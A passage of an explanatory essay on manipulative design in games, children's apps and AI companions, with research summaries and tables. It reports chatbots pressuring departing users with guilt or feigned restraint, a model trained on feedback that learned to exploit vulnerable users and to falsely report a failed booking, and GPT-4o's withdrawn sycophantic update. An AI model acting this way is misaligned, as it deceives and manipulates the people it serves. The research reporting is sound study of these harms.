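The add-on also included a storage chest, which players badly wanted because the main game had many items and nowhere to keep them. In The Escapist's *Dragon Age Designer Says DLC Not Meant to Rip Off Players*, BioWare's lead systems designer, Georg Zoeller, denied that the studio had held anything back to make more money. He said the team had tried putting a chest in the camp, but players lost their belongings because the camp kept changing, and there was no time to fix it. His explanation of the chest is believable, but it doesn't address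 the use of a character in distress to sell the add-on. No published figures show how many people bought the quest because Levi asked, rather than from the online store.

*Adopt Me!*, a pet game on the platform Roblox, has more than 50 NPCs, nine of whom mention something the player can buy. In *Investigating Players' Perceptions of Deceptive Design Practices within a 3D Gameplay Context*, King, Fitton and Cassidy (2023) showed 259 adults clips of four characters. The researchers asked whether each clip contained "dark design", which they defined as the game's creators trying to influence players in order to make money from them.

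| Character | What happens in the clip | Viewers who saw dark design |
|---|---|---|
| Doug, half man and half dog | He says he will be sad if the player doesn't buy an egg | 93% |
| Rich, a car salesman | He says the player probably can't afford anything | 86% |
| Sir Woofington, a dog with a monocle | He charms the player before the sale | 83% |
| Justin, a plain-looking man | He gives facts with a neutral expression | 26% |

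About a third of the viewers who objected to the car showroom took Rich's remark as a dare to prove him wrong. The gap between Doug and Justin is large, but the clips differ in more than the characters' manner. Doug's egg is a kind of loot box, and some viewers gave that as their reason. The definition would also cover almost any sales pitch. King and colleagues measured what people noticed, not what they bought, and players can see that Doug is trying to make them feel guilty and still buy the egg.

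### Characters in children's apps

*Advertising in Young Children's Apps* (Meyer, Adkins and colleagues, 2019) reviews research which found that children younger than about six to eight often can't tell advertising from the programme around it. This is even harder when a favourite character recommends a purchase. Meyer's team examined 135 apps played by or marketed to children aged five and under. Of these, 65 featured commercial characters, such as those from cartoons and toy ranges, and 40 had in-app purchases.

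Many of these apps just let children play with the characters, as in a Hello Kitty colouring book, so the figure of 65 doesn't measure sales pressure. But in one app, Barbie encourages the player to use dresses and shoes that are locked until someone pays. In *Strawberry Shortcake Bake Shop*, the heroine tells the child how much better the locked tool is than the free one. Her advice is true because the designers made the free tool work badly. When a researcher bought the locked tools to check, the free wooden knife had to go back and forth across a cake and could hardly finish the job, while the paid metal knife cut it in one swipe.

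Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children*, counted this kind of pressure. They recorded which apps 160 American children aged three to five used on their own devices and selected up to three per child, generally those the child had used the longest, for a total of 133 different apps. Two trained adults then played each app for 10 to 15 minutes and noted which of 11 manipulative features it contained.

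They call the relevant feature parasocial relationship pressure. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with someone who can't know you, such as a television presenter or a cartoon cat. In 33 apps (25%), characters pressed the player to keep playing or come back, and in 25 (19%), they pressed the player to buy something. When a child declines the next level in *My Talking Tom 2*, the cat asks, "Do you want to give up?" *Blockcraft 3D* sends a notification that "people are protesting your absence!" On the shop page of *Kick the Buddy*, the character the player has been hitting says, "Don't just stand there, buy something!"

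The share of children who met this pressure was much higher than the share of apps that used it. About 71% of the children had at least one most-used app in which a character urged them to keep playing, and 66% had one in which a character promoted purchases. Presumably a few very popular apps account for much of this exposure. Radesky and colleagues mention YouTube Kids, where people and characters in videos promote their own products.

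Free apps had a median of three manipulative features and paid apps had one. Children whose parents had not finished a four-year degree used apps with somewhat more of these features. Apps from PBS KIDS, a non-profit broadcaster, had none except videos that start automatically. The figures probably overstate how common such features are across all children's apps, since the researchers studied only the apps children used most. The sample also left out children who share a device with their family.

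More recent apps don't seem to pressure players any less. In *Playful but Persuasive*, Krahl, Hartwig and colleagues (2025) tested 20 free apps in German-speaking countries, each with at least 50 million downloads and Google's "Teacher Approved" badge. Two adults played each app for an hour, imitating a four-year-old by tapping whatever was brightest and accepting every offer. The researchers found emotional or sensory manipulation in 13 of the apps, including sad pets and notifications such as "I want to cuddle!" The main characters often delivered the requests to buy. The pressure usually grew as play went on, so a parent who tried an app for five minutes could easily miss it.

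These studies show that such characters are common, but not how children respond to them, because the researchers in both 2022 and 2025 were adults playing alone. To measure the effect, someone would have to give some children a version in which the cat says goodbye cheerfully and others one in which he complains, then compare how long they play and how upset they are when they stop.

### Selling the companion

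Games can also sell the characters themselves. When *Dragon Age: Origins* came out, its downloads included Shale, a sarcastic stone golem with an approval score and a personal quest like any other companion's. Shale was free with a new copy of the game, and other players could buy the download. Gifts raise a companion's approval in the game, and BioWare later released a downloadable set with one gift for each companion.

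With character lotteries, much more of a studio's income depends on the same idea. A companion players have already bought is there to make the game better, but a character on sale for a limited time also has to make players want to own her. Good writing serves both purposes. Players who love a character may be delighted to pay for her, which gives the studio a reason to write more characters like her. The problem is that the studio benefits most from players who care so much that they keep drawing after they meant to stop.

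### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Surveys have repeatedly linked spending on loot boxes to problem gambling, meaning gambling that damages a person's life. The 2018 survey *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* reports that people with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019) found the same among 1,172 people. Problem gamblers spent an average of $38.24 on loot boxes in the previous month, compared with $11.14 for people without gambling problems. These averages are imprecise because a few people spent much more, up to $2,300.

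In both surveys, the severity of people's gambling problems accounted for about 5% of the variation in their loot-box spending. That is a small to medium effect, so gambling severity is a poor predictor of what any one person will spend. Problem gamblers made up 18% of the 2019 sample but spent about a third of the money. A real game would have a smaller share of problem gamblers, and the share of its income that comes from them could be quite different. Among older teenagers, gambling severity accounted for about 12% of the variation in spending, according to *Adolescents and loot boxes*.

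Researchers disagree about what causes the link. Loot boxes might lead people into gambling, or people who already gamble too much might be drawn to loot boxes. *Beyond loot boxes* (2020) adds that a third factor might cause both. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a survey that questions people only once.

*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* reports that problem gamblers spent less in the game *Heroes of the Storm* after it stopped selling loot boxes, and that spending fell more among people with more severe problems. This was a better test of whether problem gamblers simply overspend on everything in games, because they could have spent the same money on other items. The drop suggests that the random element itself leads them to spend more. However, the drop among problem gamblers was no longer statistically significant in one version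 of the analysis, and other changes to the game over the same period might have contributed. The result also doesn't show that loot boxes turn anyone into a problem gambler.

A studio can do harm whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them, though much of the public argument is about which of these happens. Even if loot boxes only attract people with gambling problems, the studio is taking money from those least able to control their spending.

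Game companies reply that nobody has to buy anything. The maker of *Candy Crush Saga* has said that 70% of the players who completed the game never paid. King and colleagues quote this figure alongside the game's 2020 revenue of $1.19 billion. The figure shows that players could complete the game without paying, but it doesn't show how much the biggest spenders paid or whether they regretted it, and it leaves out everyone who gave up.

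Companies also say that players enjoy the surprise. In 2019 an Electronic Arts executive told a British parliamentary committee that people found its packs fun, and compared them to toys such as Kinder eggs. Many buyers surely do enjoy them, since most people who buy loot boxes are not problem gamblers. The argument is weakest for the heaviest spenders, who may buy out of compulsion as much as pleasure.

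Parental controls are the usual safeguard for children. A password on every purchase prevents a four-year-old from spending money, but it can't stop a character from asking for a purchase, or the child from asking a parent. Controls inside the apps may not work either. Krahl and colleagues found age checks for parents that allowed unlimited attempts, so a child could get through by guessing.

### Dark patterns

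Designs like withering crops are now called dark patterns, a term that originally described websites that trick their users. Zagal and colleagues brought the term to games, where they defined dark patterns as designs that creators use intentionally to cause negative experiences that are against players' best interests and likely to happen without their consent. They had some trouble reaching this definition because players sometimes welcome bad experiences and deception. People willingly play *PainStation*, which punishes them with electric shocks, and the horror game *Eternal Darkness* shows fake messages that a saved game is gone to players who want to be frightened.

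"Dark Patterns in the Design of Games" sorts its examples by whether players lose time, money or social standing. *FarmVille* players could lose all three. It was almost impossible to get ahead without paying unless you had at least eight "neighbours", so one woman who had joined to please a friend recruited her husband, two sisters, her son and his fiancée. Soon they were all planning their days around the harvest.

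The 2013 list leaves out gambling, on the grounds that gamblers have presumably made an informed choice. Later researchers have been less willing to assume this about loot boxes. King and colleagues class them as "predatory monetization", along with in-game currencies that obscure prices. The 2013 list also has no entry for characters who plead with the player. King's team added one, "emotional interpersonal persuasion", which largely overlaps with Radesky's category of parasocial pressure.

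*Level Up or Game Over* (Niknejad, Mildner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a website where players report dark patterns in mobile games under the three original headings and an added fourth, psychological tricks. Of the 1,496 games that anyone had rated, only 161 had no reports. But the site listed more than 52,000 games, and visitors to a website about dark patterns probably don't rate a typical selection.

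In *Against "Dark Game Design Patterns"*, Deterding, Stenros and Montola (2020) argue that the concept is a poor starting point. Under the 2013 definition, whether a design is dark depends on its creators' intentions and players' consent, yet the list treats features such as grinding (repeating dull tasks to make progress) as dark in themselves. Deterding's team also object that the list cites no evidence of what most players think and reflects its authors' taste for older console and PC games over the free social games that were then becoming popular.

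In practice, a designer's intentions are hard to judge, because an outsider can see that crops wither in a game but not why the designer chose this. The designer probably wants more people to return the next day and may never have thought about whether they will be miserable.

Zagal and colleagues argue that a pattern stops being dark once players understand it well enough to agree to it. A three-year-old playing with a talking cat can't do that. Understanding may not protect older children much. Krahl and colleagues cite research in which children aged 7 to 14 often recognised that a design was deceiving them, and felt more harmed as a result.

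Deterding and colleagues do see value in the questions that accompany the 2013 list, such as how likely players are to regret the money they spent. Researchers can ask that of Levi's customers, or of people who made 100 draws for a character, without having to find out what the designers intended.

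## When steering a player is fair and when it is manipulation

The argument over dark patterns is largely about intention and consent, and philosophers trying to define manipulation disagree about both. They need a definition that doesn't condemn all steering. Few people would mind a priest who points out that the statues face the same way, but many would object to a cartoon cat who shames a four-year-old into asking for money.

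### Hidden influence and open pressure

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. The weaknesses include both biases that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, and an individual's particular fears or desires.

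Susser and colleagues separate manipulation from persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. People usually notice persuasion and coercion, but they may only discover later that someone has manipulated them, and then they feel "played". Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can be justified. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may well be manipulating its customers, but the benefit might outweigh the harm.

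Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation does not have to be hidden. He borrows an example in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that people like the father are usually trying to hide their tactics and failing. They argue that once Janice notices his influence, she can take it into account like any other.

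Klenk replies that this makes manipulation depend on the person being influenced, when it should depend on the influencer. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would stop being a manipulator once the buyer saw through him, even though his behavior had not changed. Governments might then teach buyers to be more alert and leave the salesman alone.

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method because it will get someone to act, without caring whether it shows them a reason to. A salesman who flatters a buyer may believe that the car suits them, but he is still manipulating them if he would have used flattery even if it didn't. Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and suspects that it is often acceptable when parents do it to young children.

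Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery or pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Trickery leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt. Pressure makes refusing unpleasant but not impossible, such as when a patient takes a drug because the doctor would be upset if they refused. Neither idea covers every case, since nagging involves no trick and misdirection involves no pressure.

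Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, looked for criteria that also work for software. They propose four:

- Incentives: influencing people raises the reward the software receives in training.
- Intent: the software behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect an objective.
- Covertness: people don't know how the software is trying to change them.
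- Harm: people would have been better off without the software's action.

Carroll and colleagues don't combine these into a final definition, because each is hard to measure. To show harm, for example, a researcher has to estimate what a person would have done without the software and then decide which changes count as bad.

### Consent to a story

Designers can argue that players agree to steering when they enter a fiction. People who start a horror game want it to frighten them, and chess players expect traps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama and tricking opponents in games may not be wrong at all.

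In *Games and the Art of Agency*, C. Thi Nguyen (2019) argues that many people try to win a game for the sake of the struggle, which he calls striving play. In Twister, the funniest part is falling over, but it is only funny if you were really trying to stay up. For a few minutes players care about staying up, and then they drop the goal. A designer who makes players care about something artificial, including what a companion character thinks, is therefore giving them what they came for.

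But players who agree to a story have not agreed to spend real money because of it. Nguyen points out that for someone who plays poker for money, the goal inside the game is also a goal outside it. Similarly, a *Dragon Age* player who spends $7 on Levi Dryden's fortress is still $7 poorer after the game ends, even if they forget about the fortress.

This reply is weaker when applied to time. Players know that every game takes time, but they may not have agreed to a design that keeps them playing longer than they wanted. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month and, later, whether they approve of how it has changed them. Someone who wanted to play three hours a week and now plays ten didn't consent to the other seven by installing the game. The second question matters because they may still be glad of the extra hours.

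### When a score takes over

A game's goals can also spread into the rest of a player's life. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes people with rich or still-developing values who meet a simplified version of those values, often a number, and let it take over their decisions. On a European holiday, two friends of one of Nguyen's relatives refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners to meet the daily targets on their step counters.

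Using a number doesn't always lead to value capture. Someone might wear a step counter to get healthier, ask after a few months whether they feel better, and stop wearing it if they don't. They are still judging the counter by their own idea of health.

The player of *The Great Fire* who wanted a morality score of 100 was probably in no danger, because the score didn't matter once the game was over. But a daily streak affects life outside the game, because the player has to plan evenings around it. Someone who took up a game to relax may end up getting out of bed to keep the streak going.

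Choosing the game freely doesn't remove this problem. Nguyen compares value capture to clicking "agree" on a software licence, where people consent but have almost no control over the details. In *Précis of Games*, he adds that someone else designed the number to suit their own interests.

Nguyen's best evidence is a study of US law school applicants. Most seemed to care directly about a magazine's ranking of the schools and to have stopped working out what they wanted from a legal education. But employers cared about the ranking too, so applicants had a practical reason to follow it. The study can't show how often a game's points have the same effect.

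Nguyen argues that groups can also suffer value capture, and a game studio is an obvious candidate. A team may set out to make a game fun, track retention because it can't measure fun, and eventually judge every change by retention without having decided that fun matters less.

### Help that players don't know about

Designers also defend secret steering by saying that it helps players. Players who got the secretly easier boards that Ascarza and colleagues studied won more often, and more of them came back. A designer could reasonably say that these players were less frustrated and that telling them would have spoiled the effect.

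Secret help can give players a false idea of their own skill. Nguyen describes a special pleasure in finding that your abilities are only just good enough for a challenge. A player with secret help can feel that pleasure even when her abilities alone were not enough. If she concludes that she is improving, the game has led her into a false belief. Philosophers who define manipulation as trickery object to this.

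This doesn't make every easy level dishonest. Designers always fit challenges to players, and an easy level that is the same for everyone misleads nobody. Players are misled when they reasonably but wrongly assume that today's boards are as hard as yesterday's, or as a friend's. Nguyen, who took up racquetball with his wife, says it would make sense to turn down free lessons to keep their games close. If he took the lessons and then secretly missed shots, the scores would be just as close, but his wife would be wrong about how well she was playing.

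A mistake like this matters more if the player spends money because of it. Some players who paid to pass a gate after easier boards may have wanted to continue a winning streak that the software had arranged. This is a guess, because Ascarza and colleagues didn't measure whether players thought they had improved. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a hidden design takes away people's control needs evidence.

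Even if secret help does more good than harm, a studio should prefer an open method that works as well. The *Don't Starve* experiments suggest that telling players a game is adaptive need not spoil the game, so a studio could offer adaptive difficulty as a setting. Anyone who turned it on would be asking for the influence, and Carroll and colleagues accept that people can meaningfully consent to this kind of influence.

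### Harm that nobody planned

A studio may also say that it never meant to keep anyone up late or make children pester their parents. This is a good defence under Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires intention. But an algorithm can find a harmful method that nobody at the studio thought of. Carroll and colleagues describe a video recommendation system that is rewarded for engagement. It might learn to start people on a long series, because those who have already watched several hours will keep watching to avoid feeling that they wasted their time.

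Suppose a pet game lets an algorithm choose whether the cat says goodbye cheerfully or in tears, and rewards the algorithm when the child plays again the next day. At first the algorithm chooses at random. If 33% of children return after a tearful goodbye and 30% after a cheerful one, it will soon choose tears nearly every time.

To test whether the algorithm is pursuing this result, an investigator could reverse the two percentages in a simulation. If the algorithm then switches to cheerful goodbyes, it had been selecting tears for their effect on children. Carroll and colleagues would count this as a sign of intent, by which they mean a pattern in the software's behaviour, not that it has a mind. They also hold the designers responsible for making the system safe, whatever it learns.

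The studio might be at fault even without intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that foreseeable harm could be enough, as in negligence. A studio that rewards software for bringing four-year-olds back can foresee that the software may learn to use emotional pressure. Under Klenk's definition, pleading carelessness makes the studio's case worse, because a team that keeps whatever raises retention without asking how it works is manipulating players.

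### Four cases compared

The table applies these ideas to a notice that a companion approves, a hint for a player who seems stuck, a puzzle board secretly made easier, and a character who begs a child to buy something.

| | Approval pop-up | Late hint | Secretly easier board | Begging character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker gains | The player cares about the companion | The player doesn't give up | The player returns and may spend more | A sale |
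| Did someone intend the effect? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an algorithm found it |
| Is it covert? | No | Only the reason for its timing | Yes | Rarely to adults, often to young children |
| Possible harm | Little | A spoiled puzzle | A false sense of skill, extra spending | Lost money, distress |
| Manipulation as hidden influence? | No | No | Probably | Only if the child misses the sales motive |
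| Manipulation as careless influence? | Depends on the writer | No | Yes, if the studio cares only about returns | Yes |
| Manipulation as pressure? | Slightly | No | No | Yes |

The late hint is not manipulation under any of the three definitions. The player may not know that three failures triggered it, but the hint exploits no weakness and gives a true and useful fact about the puzzle.

The definitions differ most on the begging character. If manipulation must be hidden, the cat manipulates a four-year-old who thinks the cat is really sad, but not a ten-year-old who knows it is selling something and gives in anyway. Klenk would say the cat's makers are manipulating both children. Carroll and colleagues say that people who notice an influence and don't agree to it are coerced, which seems too strong for a child who could still say no. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening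 the EU AI Act*, sensibly conclude from cases like guilt trips that covertness is a good warning sign but not a reliable test.

The easier board is the reverse case, since it puts no pressure on anyone but works without the player's knowledge. An investigator has to look for both pressure and secrecy, because looking only for pressure would miss the board and looking only for secrecy might miss the cat.

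### Questions for an assessor

Someone can assess a game without settling which definition of manipulation is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Anne Barnhill's advice to identify the feature people object to and ask whether it is a problem. To judge how a game steers players, an assessor would need to know who benefits, whether players would object if they found out, and whether they can quit without losing anything.

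A studio's choices when its interests conflict with its players' are good evidence of who benefits from the steering. For example, a studio that gives its easiest boards to past spenders rather than to players who are stuck is probably trying to get more money from the spenders.

To find out whether players would object, the assessor can explain the steering to a sample of them and ask. Carroll and colleagues warn that people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so the assessor should word the question carefully. Players may also approve of a habit because the game has already changed what they want, so the assessor should ask some people before they start playing. Parents would have to answer for young children, and to do that they would need to see what the character says.

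Whether players are free to leave is harder to judge, because any good game makes them want to know what happens next. Nguyen, quoted in Camp's reply to him, counts a goal as temporary if a person can drop it without serious damage to their lasting values or sense of who they are. Most players could give up a puzzle game without that kind of damage and still lose something the designer added to keep them playing, such as a streak worth 280 coins or 80 failed draws that count towards a guaranteed character. An assessor can list everything a player loses by staying away for a week, then ask the studio what purpose each loss serves besides bringing the player back.

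## How chatbots and AI characters use the same methods

An assessor could list similar losses for some chatbots. AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, now offer levels, streaks and daily rewards like those in mobile games, and some respond to a goodbye with a plea to stay. A general assistant such as ChatGPT has no affection meter, but training on users' ratings can teach it to flatter users.

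### Affection meters and daily rewards

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has animated characters that combine the approval score of a role-playing game with the streak of a mobile game. One of them is Ani, which 404 Media calls Grok's "flagship romantic anime girl". Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested the characters between November 2025 and January 2026. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that users raise their relationship level by spending time talking to a character and doing things it "likes". Keeping up a streak unlocks clothes for the character, and phone notifications invite users to continue the conversation.

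Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, recorded a scripted tour of five of the most popular companion apps and noted every feature that might manipulate users. Replika, Linky and Paradot give each relationship a level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. They also give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky has a lottery for cards of varying rarity. In Replika, the companion's avatar appears in the background of the subscription page and reacts warmly when the user buys things for it.

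Unlike most approval scores, these meters reward long conversations. In Grok, talking for longer raises the level, which gives the user a reason to keep talking, whatever the subject. In *Baldur's Gate 3*, approval depends mainly on which reply the player picks, so a long conversation can easily lower it.

Neither review measured whether levels make people talk more. Nomi, another of the five apps, has no levels, mini-games or shop, so an app can attract users without them. Rauh and colleagues also saw only what a new user sees, and these apps change often.

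### What happens when a user says goodbye

People leave a game by closing it, but chatbot users often say that they are going. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer conversations. A goodbye gives a chatbot a cue that few games get, while the user is still there to read the reply.

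The researchers tested how six companion apps respond to this cue. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user and exchanged four messages with a character. The researchers then sent a goodbye, and two people judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) |
| Replika | 62 (31%) |
| Character.ai | 53 (26.5%) |
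| Chai | 27 (13.5%) |
| Flourish | 0 |

The first five apps average 37.4%. Including Flourish, a well-being app run as a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31.2%. Neither figure estimates how often real users get such replies, because the study weighted every app equally and an AI wrote the user's side of the conversation.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the character. In 13%, the character tried to restrain the user, for instance by grabbing an arm. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. Some of the manipulation may come from how the characters were written rather than from the companies. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and one written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object when somebody leaves.

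De Freitas and colleagues built their own AI companion, Jessie, to measure the effect on people. After chatting with Jessie for 15 minutes, 1,161 American adults each sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further seconds, on average |
|---|---|---|
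| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The "one more thing" reply increased the number of messages more than tenfold, but from almost none, and it kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. Users also have to write back to learn what the one more thing is. The participants were in a paid session and said goodbye because the instructions told them to, so people with a real reason to leave might not have stayed.

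Curiosity helped explain why the "one more thing" reply worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. After Jessie grabbed one person by the arm, they offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". A company that counts messages would record that reply as engagement, and the arm-grabbing version would beat the friendly goodbye in an A/B test that measured only messages.

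A company that also tracked complaints might choose differently. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and predicted, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The arm-grabbing reply scored 74 and the needy one 70, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The "one more thing" reply, which had held people longest, scored lowest at 43.

People rated that reply as more manipulative than the neutral one. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the same research, adds that perceiving manipulative intent weakens the effect of curiosity. This partly supports Susser and colleagues' argument that people can take an influence into account once they notice it. But noticing it doesn't always make people leave, since angry users also write back.

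Guilt had no measurable effect in these short chats, but it may have more effect in relationships that last for months. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), 16 people described romantic relationships with AI companions that they had begun between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chats. One told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he asked what was worrying it. Another had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision.

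When a woman tried to break up with her companion on Character.ai, it threatened to kill itself. A user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have been in character. But the woman didn't know the book, and the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship. Chen and Hiniker recruited some participants by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so their study doesn't show how common such cases are.

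### Learning to please from users' behaviour

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers asked for these goodbyes in a chatbot's instructions or whether the models learned them in training. Training could produce them without anyone asking for them, if it rewards replies that keep people talking.

The company behind Chai, one of the six apps in the farewell study, published an early example of training for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that drafts several replies to each message. A second model, trained on signals from users' behaviour, scores the drafts, and the software rejects the low-scoring ones. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. By comparison, EA's difficulty adjustment raised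 engagement by at most 9%, though the two companies measured different things.

Despite its history of training for long conversations, Chai had the lowest rate of clingy goodbyes among the five apps that used such tactics. This suggests that such training doesn't have to make a chatbot pressure users to stay, though one app can't settle the question and the company may have changed its system between 2023 and 2025.

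A developer can also train a model on ratings, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. This may still lead to harm, although it seems safer because users are saying what they like. A few users may like replies that harm them, and the model can often identify those users from the conversation.

Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot that they are tempted to start drinking again. Ninety-eight of them give a thumbs-up to an honest answer 70% of the time and to encouragement to drink 10% of the time. The other two give a thumbs-up to an honest answer 10% of the time and to encouragement 90% of the time.

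| What the chatbot does | Expected thumbs-up from 100 people |
|---|---|
| Answers everyone honestly | 68.8 |
| Encourages everyone to drink | 11.6 |
| Encourages only the two who like it | 70.4 |

The third policy scores highest. It gains only 1.6 thumbs-up per 100 people, but training can still favour it because training adjusts the model towards whatever scores higher. The company would see a slightly better average rating, and 98 of the 100 users would notice nothing wrong.

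In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that a model can learn to manipulate the users who are susceptible to it. They repeatedly trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In a therapy scenario, they made 2% of the users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave high ratings when it supported their harmful wishes. The trained model encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It identified them from background details, even when nothing stated that they were gullible. The equivalent in the pet game would be software that learned which children to show the crying cat.

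The obvious remedies had mixed results. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data made little difference in the therapy scenario, even when they made up three quarters of it. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In one scenario, the chatbot had to book a trip but the booking tool failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. Filtering the training data stopped the lying, but the chatbot began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after the harmful training.

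These results depend on how the simulated users behaved, and the researchers call one of their scenarios unrealistic. The study shows that training can teach a model to find vulnerable users when their ratings reward it, but not how many real people give such ratings. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the real people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Those judges were strangers to the models, while a chatbot's regular users may have told it a lot about themselves.

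### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, a version of this problem reached the public. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ("Sycophancy" is the usual name in AI research for telling people what they want to hear.)

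OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Because the company had changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

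OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the favourable numbers. A studio that judges a companion by how many players return could make the same mistake.

The mistake was harder to correct than it would be in most games. The companions in *Baldur's Gate 3* declared their love too soon because a threshold was set too low, and a designer could raise it. OpenAI had no such number to change, so it first added instructions that reduced the flattery and then restored the whole earlier model.

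In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI also promised to refine its training and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the later account, it said it would test for sycophancy before releases and hold a model back over problems with its personality, even if the A/B tests looked good. These commitments show that a developer can treat flattery as a fault even when users reward it, but not whether later models flattered people less.

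Excessive agreement was still a theme in Chen and Hiniker's 2026 interviews, though mostly with other companies' products. One woman told her AI companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that this was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often.

### Game characters that compose their own lines

Games have adopted LLM-driven characters more slowly than companion apps have. In 2025, *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who could talk with players. Players soon got him to swear, and Epic Games, the game's maker, quickly patched the problem. Krafton, which publishes the shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, has built PUBG Ally, a teammate that players can speak to during a match. *From NPCs to Teammates* (AI and Games Conference, 2026), the outline of a talk that a Krafton speaker was due to give in November, mentions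 lessons from releasing PUBG Ally to players but gives no results.

*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 research papers and found several reasons why studios hesitate to use these characters. Response times ranged from 2.6 to 15 seconds, which is a long wait in the middle of a fight. Studios also have to pay for every player's conversations, and testers can't check every line before release, as the Darth Vader case showed. Characters had long-term memory in only 31% of the papers, so many of these NPCs would forget a player whom an AI companion would remember.

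One system in the review avoids some of these problems. Before the game comes out, a language model writes several versions of each line in different emotional tones. During play, a simpler algorithm chooses among them according to the player's reactions. Designers can therefore read everything a character might say, but they would still have to study the algorithm's choices to learn which players hear which tone.

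The best evidence on how open conversation affects players comes from *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 130 people, with an average age of about 21, to two versions of a game about organising a university festival. Players chose from prewritten replies in one version, while in the other they typed whatever they liked and an LLM answered.

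| Average rating | Written replies | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mental load when creating a promotional image | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Mental load when building a relationship | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Sense of autonomy | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Ease of use | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Trust | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Overall experience | 5.8 | 5.7 |

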